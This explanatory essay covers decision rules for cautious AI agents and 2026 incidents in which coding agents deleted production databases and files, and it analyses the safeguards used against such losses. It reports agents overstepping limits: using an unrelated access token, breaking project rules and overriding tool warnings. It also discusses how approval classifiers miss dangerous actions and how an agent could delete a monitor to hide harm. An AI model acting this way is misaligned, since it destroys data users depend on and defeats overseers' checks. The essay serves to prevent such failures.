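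The threshold has to reflect the size of the possible loss. When the risk of loss is 1 in 500, deleting without checking has an expected value of about −1, yet a shield with a 99.5% threshold could permit it. A 99.9% threshold roughly matches the break-even risk of 1 in 1,001, but a more valuable database would require a higher threshold.

### Judging actions by their lowest expectation

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) sets out a well-known rule in economics for decisions with a range of probabilities. The decision-maker works out each action's expected value under every probability in the range, then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. With a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the lowest expected values are −1.00 for deleting at once, 0 for leaving the database alone and 0.948 for checking first, so the rule recommends checking.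 The rule based only on the worst state advised against checking because it gave no weight to the chance that the database was a test copy.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if following this rule, and that their preferences determine the set of probabilities. One axiom requires that a person who prefers one option to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same certain payoff. The theorem shows that this kind of caution is coherent, but an agent can't use it to decide which probabilities belong in the set.

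*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares the rule with a stricter standard, under which one action counts as better only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. Over the range above, neither deleting at once nor doing nothing counts as better than the other by this standard. But checking first does better than both throughout the range, so both standards favor it.

Robust Markov decision processes extend the idea to a series of decisions. As Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. The agent plans as if an opponent chose the probabilities after seeing its policy.

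To make the worst case efficient to compute, researchers usually assume rectangularity, which lets the opponent choose the probabilities in each state independently of the other states. An algorithm can then work it out one state at a time.

Rectangularity is convenient, but it can make the agent too pessimistic. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a failure rate between 1% and 5%. Under rectangularity, all ten steps can have the 5% rate, and the task then fails about 40% of the time. If the designer knows that at most two steps can have the 5% rate and the rest stay at 1%, the worst-case failure rate drops to about 17%. Grand-Clément also covers sets with such limits, including one named "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice".

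*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) shows that when state is hidden, an agent's worst-case value can depend on whether the opponent fixes the probabilities once or chooses them again at each step. When the agent can observe the full state, the two versions often give the same value. With hidden state, a designer may therefore have to decide whether an unreliable backup service has one unknown failure rate or a rate that could change before every request. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) allows the probabilities to change at each step.

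### Hypotheses that leave things open

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of complete hypotheses about the world, and the usual guarantees require the true hypothesis to be on the list. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unrealistic because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no list a computer could handle would include a full description of it.

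Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, uses hypotheses that can leave some probabilities unspecified. For example, a hypothesis might put an option's success rate between 40% and 80% without assigning probabilities to the values in that range. The agent averages over whatever has a probability and assumes the worst about the rest.

A hypothesis can be true even if it describes only a small part of the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that make a prediction about only one recommended action in each state. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward the best policy would have gotten, so a bound on regret limits how much reward the agent loses while it learns.

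Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices. In one test, an unknown mechanism sets new success rates each round, between 30% and 70% for the first option and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always chooses the second option, which guarantees a success rate of at least 40%. Even if the first option succeeds again and again, the agent doesn't switch, because the mechanism could lower that option's rate once it does. This is sensible against an opponent but wasteful if the rates are in fact stable.

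Another test measures how much reward the agent loses by being this cautious. The agent chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which usually gives a higher reward but, in risky worlds, occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent allows for both safe and risky worlds without giving either a probability, while the Bayesian agent starts with a fixed estimate.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
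|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimates 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimates 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, estimates 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

With a correct estimate of the risk, the Bayesian agent does as well as the cautious agent in risky worlds and has about a hundredth of the cautious agent's regret in mostly safe ones. It does badly only when it mistakes a 99% risk for a 1% risk, an extreme error. Both agents had the risky worlds among their hypotheses from the start, so the experiment tests the effect of a wrong probability but not of a missing hypothesis, which is the main reason for the theory.

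### An agent that respects precedent

Designers can't list every disaster an agent should avoid. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids disasters nobody has specified. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates them with Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold β, perhaps 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

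The agent also has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action for it. If every policy's worst-case value is zero, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks when it guesses that the mentor's actions would earn more reward than its own cautious plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before. If the event is the deletion of a live database, the agent has both the true model and a "doomed" model, which makes identical predictions until the first deletion and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two before a deletion, so the doomed model keeps its probability relative to the true one. If the agent's pessimism, β, is high enough, it includes the doomed model in its worst-case reasoning and gives any plan that starts with the deletion a value of zero. It therefore does something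 else or asks the mentor.

The probability that the agent never causes the event without the mentor is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the initial probability of the doomed model. If w is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999%. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action can reduce the pessimism required, because the agent becomes more confident in the true model and the doomed model gains probability with it.

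The theorem applies to harmless novelties as well as disasters, since the agent doesn't need to tell them apart. A very pessimistic agent might therefore ask the mentor even before deleting its first test copy. Over time, though, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its chance of asking falls towards zero.

These results assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make that nearly certain by including every model a computer could in principle simulate, but nobody can run an agent that considers them all. They present this agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

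### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar set of plausible theories to check each action separately. Their guardrail finds the theory in the set that gives the action the highest probability of harm and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

To choose the set, they rank the theories by their current probability. A theory stays in if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose an agent has three theories about an old database:

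| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm from deletion, if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The database is a test copy | 90% | 0% |
| It is probably a test copy | 9% | 0.1% |
| It may well be in use | 1% | 20% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.2%, so a guardrail that used the average would permit deletion under a 1% limit. With α at 5%, the set leaves out the third theory and the bound is 0.1%, so the guardrail also permits deletion. With α at 0.5%, the set includes all three theories, the bound is 20% and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

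Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the set. The highest estimate of the probability of harm in the set is then always at least the true probability. The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent, so it can cover an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

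The guardrail was tested on a simulated game with ten options, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. The agent began with 1,024 equally probable theories, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and both deaths and rewards were low. The game ended if the guardrail rejected all ten options, but an agent partway through a task can't always stop. When α was close to one, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and usually underestimated the harm from actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

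A limit on the risk of each action also allows total risk to build up. If every action has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result in 25 actions is about 93%. An agent that takes thousands of actions would need a far lower limit for each, or a separate limit on total risk.

Bengio and colleagues raise another problem with how an agent learns about harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. Their predictions match as long as the records are accurate. If an agent deletes a live database and the system that monitors it, the records contain no sign of harm, and the evidence favours the theory about records. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set, so the guardrail could still block the first act of tampering if tampering is harm under the true theory.

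### Asking someone who knows

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must decide when to ask a mentor for help but never learns how close its own actions came to disaster. They measure success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because a single catastrophe can't be undone. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

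In the worst case, any agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But an agent's rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor can both approach zero over time if what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations, and if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same idea to actions with lasting effects. The agent acts by itself in situations similar to ones it has asked about, and asks for help in others.

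The result depends on what counts as similar. Two databases can have almost the same name, size and age while only one of them is live. An agent that sees only those three features may wrongly apply the mentor's advice about one to the other. If it also sees recent connections, the two look quite different. The agent therefore has to observe the features that distinguish such cases before it can tell that it needs help.

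The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that asks someone who knows no more about the database than it does inherits that person's mistakes. The mentor also has to be available, and Waymo's remote workers were not available to many of the cars waiting at dark traffic lights.

### A state that nobody listed

Suppose a reporting service reads from the test copy through a link that everyone has forgotten. The agent's model has only two states, "test" and "live", and neither includes this link. The check correctly identifies the database as a test copy, the shield allows the deletion, and the reporting service fails. A stricter threshold would not help, because the harmful state was never in the consistent set. A belief has the same problem, since Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

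Sometimes an agent can tell that its model is wrong. If an observation fits none of the listed states, the consistent set becomes empty, and a designer can program the agent to stop and report the mismatch. The monitors that Strauss and Mitsch derived from their RSS proof work in a similar way. But the result of the database check fits the model, so the agent does not detect a problem.

More data may not help either. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the true theory is not among those the agent considers and the observations are independent, belief concentrates on the theories that match the data most closely overall. A theory can predict thousands of routine deletions correctly and still be wrong about the rare one that does serious damage. As routine successes accumulate, the agent becomes more confident in the theory.

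Designers can try to make the model broad enough in advance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters for safety and to overestimate the range of effects where feasible. Similarly, the shield stays valid if its designers list too many possible changes, but not if they list too few.

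Adding possibilities to the model can make the agent too cautious to be useful, though. If the model includes the possibility that deleting any database might break some unknown service, it covers the forgotten link, but the shield then blocks every deletion. To make the agent useful again, designers have to give it an observation that can rule out the new possibility, such as a complete log of everything that has connected to the database over the past year.

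## How do software agents fail on what they have not checked, and what restrains them?

In 2026 several developers lost live data to AI agents that had misjudged what they were deleting. In the best-documented cases, the agent could have caught the mistake beforehand with a check that took seconds. The evidence is uneven because it comes mostly from the developers' own posts, and the companies that have replied sell the products involved.

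### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. Within two days, PocketOS's founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The deletion required an access token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also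 allowed volumes to be deleted. Railway's programming interface (API) required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. The reply is useful as a list of things to check, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake without access to what caused it.

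Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the API call and adds details about tokens and backups. Taken together, the two accounts suggest that the agent acted without establishing any of these facts:

| Unobserved fact | What was true |
|---|---|
| Which environment the volume belonged to | It held the production data |
| What the token allowed | Access to everything in the account |
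| Whether the deletion could be undone | The API deleted at once, while Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo |
| Where the backups were | The volume's own backups went with it, but Railway had other copies offsite |
| Whether anyone wanted a deletion | Nobody had asked for one |

Crane writes that he too had no idea the token could delete volumes, and he believed that his latest recoverable backup was three months old. Railway later restored all the data, so the deletion was reversible, but nobody at PocketOS could have known that on the Friday. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails.

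Crane complains that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

Asking Crane would still have prevented the deletion, even though he was wrong about the token and the backups, because he only had to know that he didn't want a volume deleted. The person an agent asks does not always need to know the state of the system better than the agent does, because that person's wishes may settle the matter.

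### A live database in the wrong field

In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, direct access to the live database of a personal website, and within ten minutes the database was empty. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and collects the developer's post and later write-ups.

The agent was using a tool called Prisma to repair the database's schema, which defines its tables. To plan a change, that version of Prisma could replay all earlier changes on a disposable copy called a shadow database, which it empties at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent entered the live database's address in the field for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

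Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated set of changes that Prisma replayed did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The command, "migrate diff", compared two versions of a schema, so an agent told to be careful with deletions might not have recognised it as a deletion. It sounded harmless but was dangerous because of the role of one database, which the agent got wrong.

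### Folders that led somewhere else

The third case rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since been removed. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported it on 25 September 2026, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses stock options. He had told it to copy the files it needed, test its corrections on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing.

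The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the live project. According to Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and the other 48,218, by the developer's calculation, to the live project.

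The deletion also damaged the project's local Git history, the record of earlier versions that a developer would normally use to restore lost files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no current copy elsewhere.

This agent had a clear instruction and appears to have tried to follow it. It assumed that everything inside the mirror was part of the mirror, as is true of most folders. A command that lists junctions would have revealed the mistake. The ten earlier successes were poor evidence that the eleventh task was safe. Even if all the tasks had been alike, ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The eleventh task also differed from the others because it required deleting a whole tree of folders.

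### How many such cases there are

Other reports follow the same pattern. One user writes in *Critical Bug Report* that Google's coding tool Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, wiped a database while trying to reset an administrator's password. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

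Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells protection against such damage. The public reports can't show how often agents fail in this way or which model is safest, because nobody counts the sessions in which an agent deleted the right thing. Claude may appear in so many of the reports partly because many developers use it.

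*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour by its own agents, which includes deleting shared code branches after misreading an instruction and attempting to change the structure of a production database. The company separates two causes that public reports often mix together. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by believing that a shared resource is only for testing. The PocketOS agent did both, while the agent that followed the junctions made only the second kind of error, so better obedience would not have helped it.

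### Written instructions

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to tell it to be careful. Developers do this at several levels, from general documents about how a model should behave to rules for a single project.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets the general aim of being helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Claude Code's built-in instructions, available in an unofficial copy titled *Executing Actions with Care*, are more specific. The agent should "consider the reversibility and blast radius of actions" (the blast radius is everything an action might affect). It may freely edit local files and run tests, but it should check with the user before doing anything that is hard to reverse or that affects shared systems. The stated reason is that a pause does little harm.

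OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells the assistant to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. To address mistakes in carrying out a task, it recommends measures including controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's later explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

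Both companies leave the agent to judge when it is uncertain enough to ask a question, rather than requiring it to assume the worst. Asking about intent would have exposed only some of the mistakes above. In the July case, the developer plainly wanted the schema repaired, but the agent was wrong about the role of a database. It could not have known to ask about an assumption it didn't notice it was making.

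Agents also break instructions that do apply. Cursor's rules prohibited the PocketOS agent from running destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. The agent deleted a volume, which is not a Git command, but its reply acknowledged that this was far worse than running one. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that something outside the model has to stop the action.

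### Asking the user

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. A permission prompt relies on a person to catch what the agent has not checked, which works only if the person reads the prompt and knows the relevant fact.

Most people seem not to read these prompts closely. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of them, then put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without being told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session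 to about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in someone else's codebase, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. But the experiment was easier than the real cases in one respect, because anyone who read the command could tell it was dangerous. A prompt in the July case would have shown a routine schema comparison, with a database address in a field that would have alarmed only someone familiar with Prisma.

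Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is some evidence that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones, although a user may reject a plan for reasons other than safety.

Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some shell commands in advance. Nearly all of these users had allowed either any command or any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Requiring approval for everything can therefore leave an agent with less supervision than requiring it less often.

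### Automatic approval

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions instead of the user. An earlier version worked in three tiers:

1. Actions that only read files, and others on a fixed list or in the user's own narrow rules, go ahead.
2. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
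3. Everything else, including shell commands and deletions elsewhere, goes to the classifier. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first has blocked.

As a cautious default, the classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the user may have meant another job or the one it picked may belong to someone else.

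The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has little information about the state of the system. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results of the agent's commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. If the agent proposes to delete job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether that name came from a query or was made up. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that a risky action may get through when Claude lacks context about the user's environment.

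Anthropic has since supplied some of that context. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before the agent runs a Git command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether a destination is public or private before the agent sends code there. After the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were malicious actions rather than honest mistakes, but the result suggests that a classifier improves when it can observe more.

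Its miss rate depends heavily on the test. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic. The rest come from a stress test that BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out vaguely worded requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services and remove old files.

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
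| Commands planted in the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the changes | Not given | 7% |
| Real actions in which the agent went too far | 52 | 17% |
| Actions following vague requests | 142 | 81% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's history.

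The 81% is only partly comparable with Anthropic's results, because it seems to include dangerous actions that never reached the classifier. BestHub's totals imply that an earlier tier let through 51 of the 142 dangerous actions. The classifier missed 64 of the other 91, or 70%. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, and another Claude model did most of the labelling, with some human checks, so a different judge might have called fewer of the actions dangerous. Even allowing generously for that, the classifier seems to do much worse when the danger depends on what a vague request meant than when it is visible in the command.

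False blocks affected 0.4% of 10,000 actions in ordinary use by Anthropic's staff, but 20% of the harmless actions in the stress test. At 0.4%, a session of 200 actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false block. A false block usually does little harm, because Claude looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude has to ask the user, and the program ends if no user is present.

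The classifier is still better than prompts for most people. In the tester experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it let through. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

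Business-plan users who adopted auto mode also completed about 25% more code changes, although eager adopters may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice is sound for someone who reads every command, but the experiment suggests that few people continue to do so throughout a long session.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

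Prompts and classifiers require a judgment about each action. A sandbox avoids this by restricting which files and network connections the agent's commands can use. If it confines deletions to a folder whose contents nobody needs, the agent can be wrong about those contents without doing harm.

In the September case, a sandbox that checked the real location of each file would have stopped the script at the first junction. But the developer was using Windows, where, as Antipov notes, Claude Code's built-in sandbox works only if the user has installed a Linux layer. Sandboxes also take effort to maintain because each new ability needs its own configuration. Many useful tasks also require access to the systems the sandbox is meant to protect.

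Narrow access tokens work on the same principle. If the token in PocketOS's files had allowed changes only to web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, whatever the agent believed about the volume. This protection works only if someone has chosen the right limits beforehand. Crane's team thought it had limited its token, but the token had no such limit.

### Checks and dry runs

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. In Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, the "plan" command lists the changes that "apply" would make. This dry run did not protect Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club.

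In early 2026, Grigorev used Claude Code to set up a second website on the same infrastructure as an existing one. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Claude advised against sharing the infrastructure. Grigorev went ahead but forgot to upload the state file, in which Terraform records what already exists. Fortune (2026) reports that this mistake confused the automation about what was real and what was safe to delete, and that the automation erased the production system instead of cleaning up duplicates. The deletion included two and a half years of records and the snapshots meant for recovering them.

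A discussion of Grigorev's account quotes him as saying that he let the agent run both the plan and the apply commands (dsr12 (2026), in *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*). One commenter there objected that the two steps are separate so that someone can read the plan in between. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, also lists the missing state file and a mode without permission checks among the causes, and describes each decision as reasonable in isolation. A dry run also depends on the tool's own information, so a plan based on the wrong state file can be wrong in the same way as the agent.

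Prisma has since built the checks into its tool. The company's article *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) blames such losses more on tools than on agents, because tools offer commands that destroy data and then rely on warnings. Agents often override these warnings. In one case, an agent dropped 87 tables after its settings pointed it at a production database. Madden also notes that error messages in such tools commonly include the option that bypasses the protection.

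Prisma 8, released in 2026, plans a change by comparing two versions of the schema without connecting to any database, so there is no longer a shadow database to confuse with a live one. Every database carries a marker that records its schema version, and a change runs only if that version matches the one it starts from. Each operation also has a precheck, which confirms a fact about the database immediately before the operation runs.

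When an update to a development database would destroy data, Prisma 8 stops and lists the operations responsible. A user or agent can then accept those operations, but their acceptance does not cover anything else the command might delete.

Madden presents the marker as protection against a wrong connection address, but it protects only when the two databases are at different versions. A test database and a live one often have the same schema, and the marker then matches both. A change meant to delete a column from the test copy would pass the check on the live database too, because the marker records a database's structure and not who depends on it.

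### Rules enforced at run time

Prisma 8 can also check each query as the application runs. A developer can have it reject any command that deletes or updates rows without specifying which ones, or can mark a connection as read-only. This resembles a shield, but it examines the wording of a command instead of calculating the states that might follow.

Rules of this kind are fast and predictable, and an agent can't argue with them. They are also easy to satisfy by accident. A deletion command that specifies a condition would pass even if the condition happened to match every row. A list of forbidden deletion commands would not have blocked "migrate diff" in July. Madden accepts that a rule in Prisma applies only to commands that go through Prisma. An agent with the database's password can connect directly and run any command.

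Claude Code's classifier has a few absolute rules. For example, it is meant never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside service, even if the user asks for it. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such a rule suits actions that are rarely legitimate. Deletion is harder to treat this way because agents often have good reasons to delete things.

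### Delayed deletion

Railway's main response to the PocketOS case was to make the mistake reversible. Since late April 2026, volumes deleted through the API have been recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the dashboard already were. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents this as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent".

The delay works even if nobody knows what the volume was for. The company pays for two more days of storage if the agent was right, and somebody restores the data if it was wrong. In the database example from the theory of agents, the loss of a live database was set at 1,000, and a check was worth making only above a risk of 1 in 20,000. If an undo reduced the loss to 10, that threshold would rise to 1 in 200.

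An undo feature protects data only if it covers the deletion method the agent uses. Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API deleted data permanently. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that was allowed to remove temporary Office files but deleted 15 years of family photos. It used terminal commands, which bypass the Mac's Trash, and the owner recovered the photos only because Apple's cloud storage keeps deleted files for 30 days.

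The copy must also be stored where the action cannot reach it. PocketOS's volume backups were in the deleted volume, and the September developer's Git history was in a folder that the script emptied. Grigorev's snapshots were deleted along with his database. With these copies, all three could have recovered from a smaller mistake.

Railway says its built-in agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, writes that he asked the agent to analyse a connection error and that it deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty one. The thread contains no explanation from Railway, so it is unclear whether the review step failed or he approved a change without understanding it.

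Delay also helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane noticed within minutes because the loss stopped his customers from working. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. A longer window would help, but it would also keep data that someone may have had good reason to erase. Every service that depends on the deleted volume also stays down until the volume is restored.

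## Does the driving rule carry over to software agents?

Drivers have to stop in time because nobody can undo a collision. A software agent can sometimes undo what it has done, so a version of the drivers' rule for agents should cover both stopping and reversing:

> An agent may act only if, in every state consistent with its observations and the permitted assumptions, it or its operators can halt or undo the action's effects before they do serious harm.

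The consistent set contains every state that the agent's observations don't rule out. The permitted assumptions then remove some of those states, as reasonable assumptions do in RSS. Because the rule covers only "serious harm", the agent may risk small losses, so it can read files, try things out on a copy and ask questions.

A single recovery plan has to work in every state that the agent will be unable to tell apart. Suppose a folder belongs to either the test system or the live one. Each system has its own backup, and restoring the wrong backup overwrites good data. Either backup would work for its own system, but an agent that can't find out which system the folder came from has no usable recovery plan, so it must not delete the folder.

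### Stopping distance in software

Most terms in the drivers' rule have a counterpart for agents.

| On the road | For a software agent |
|---|---|
| Clear distance | The state that the agent has verified |
| Response time | The delay before someone notices an error |
| Braking distance | Effects that still occur after a halt, such as jobs already in a queue |
| Speed | How much the agent changes between checks |
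| Braking to a halt | Halting, then restoring what has changed |

The arithmetic is similar too. If an agent makes r changes a minute, its operators take t minutes to notice an error and halt it, and q changes are already in a queue, the number of wrong changes is

r·t + q

Suppose an agent updates 50 customer records a minute, half an hour passes before anyone notices a mistake, and 200 queued updates still run after that. That makes 1,700 wrong records. If staff can repair only 500 before customers suffer, the agent must work at no more than (500 − 200)/30 = 10 records a minute. It could also work at full speed and wait for a check after every 300 records.

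People react too slowly for halting to be enough on its own. The script that followed folder junctions in September 2026 deleted more than 500 files a second, so an owner who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost over 5,000 files. If a single wrong action would do serious harm, slowing the agent down is not enough either, and the agent has to verify the state first or make the action reversible.

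The drivers' rule works because drivers can see where their view ends, hidden road users have a top speed, stopping is usually safe, duties to different road users rarely conflict, and most people follow the same conventions. Software meets these conditions only in part, and the gaps differ between deleting old files, converting a live service's records to a new format, paying an invoice and giving someone advice.

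### Where the view ends

A driver who can't see behind a van can see the van and knows to slow down, but software often hides things without any sign that something is hidden. The junctions in the September case looked like ordinary folders, so the agent had no visible cue to be cautious.

An agent can often find out which files a deletion will affect by running a command that prints every file's real location. But it can't learn from this check which people and programs depend on those files, because file systems don't record that.

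A live service usually keeps a log of connections, but the log covers a limited period. If the log goes back one week, a program that connects once a month has about a three in four chance of being missing from it. A year of logs would show that program, though perhaps not one that runs only when another system fails.

An agent that pays an invoice can see the account number but not who controls the account. An agent that gives advice knows little beyond what the person has written. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot suggests putting a bowl in the microwave, the child may pick a metal one. The chatbot can't see the bowl, but it can specify a microwave-safe one. If the child understands that instruction, it is suitable whatever bowls are in the kitchen.

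### How fast hidden things can matter

Remembering that a lane was clear helps a planner only because cars have a top speed, which limits how far a car could have moved since the planner last observed the lane.

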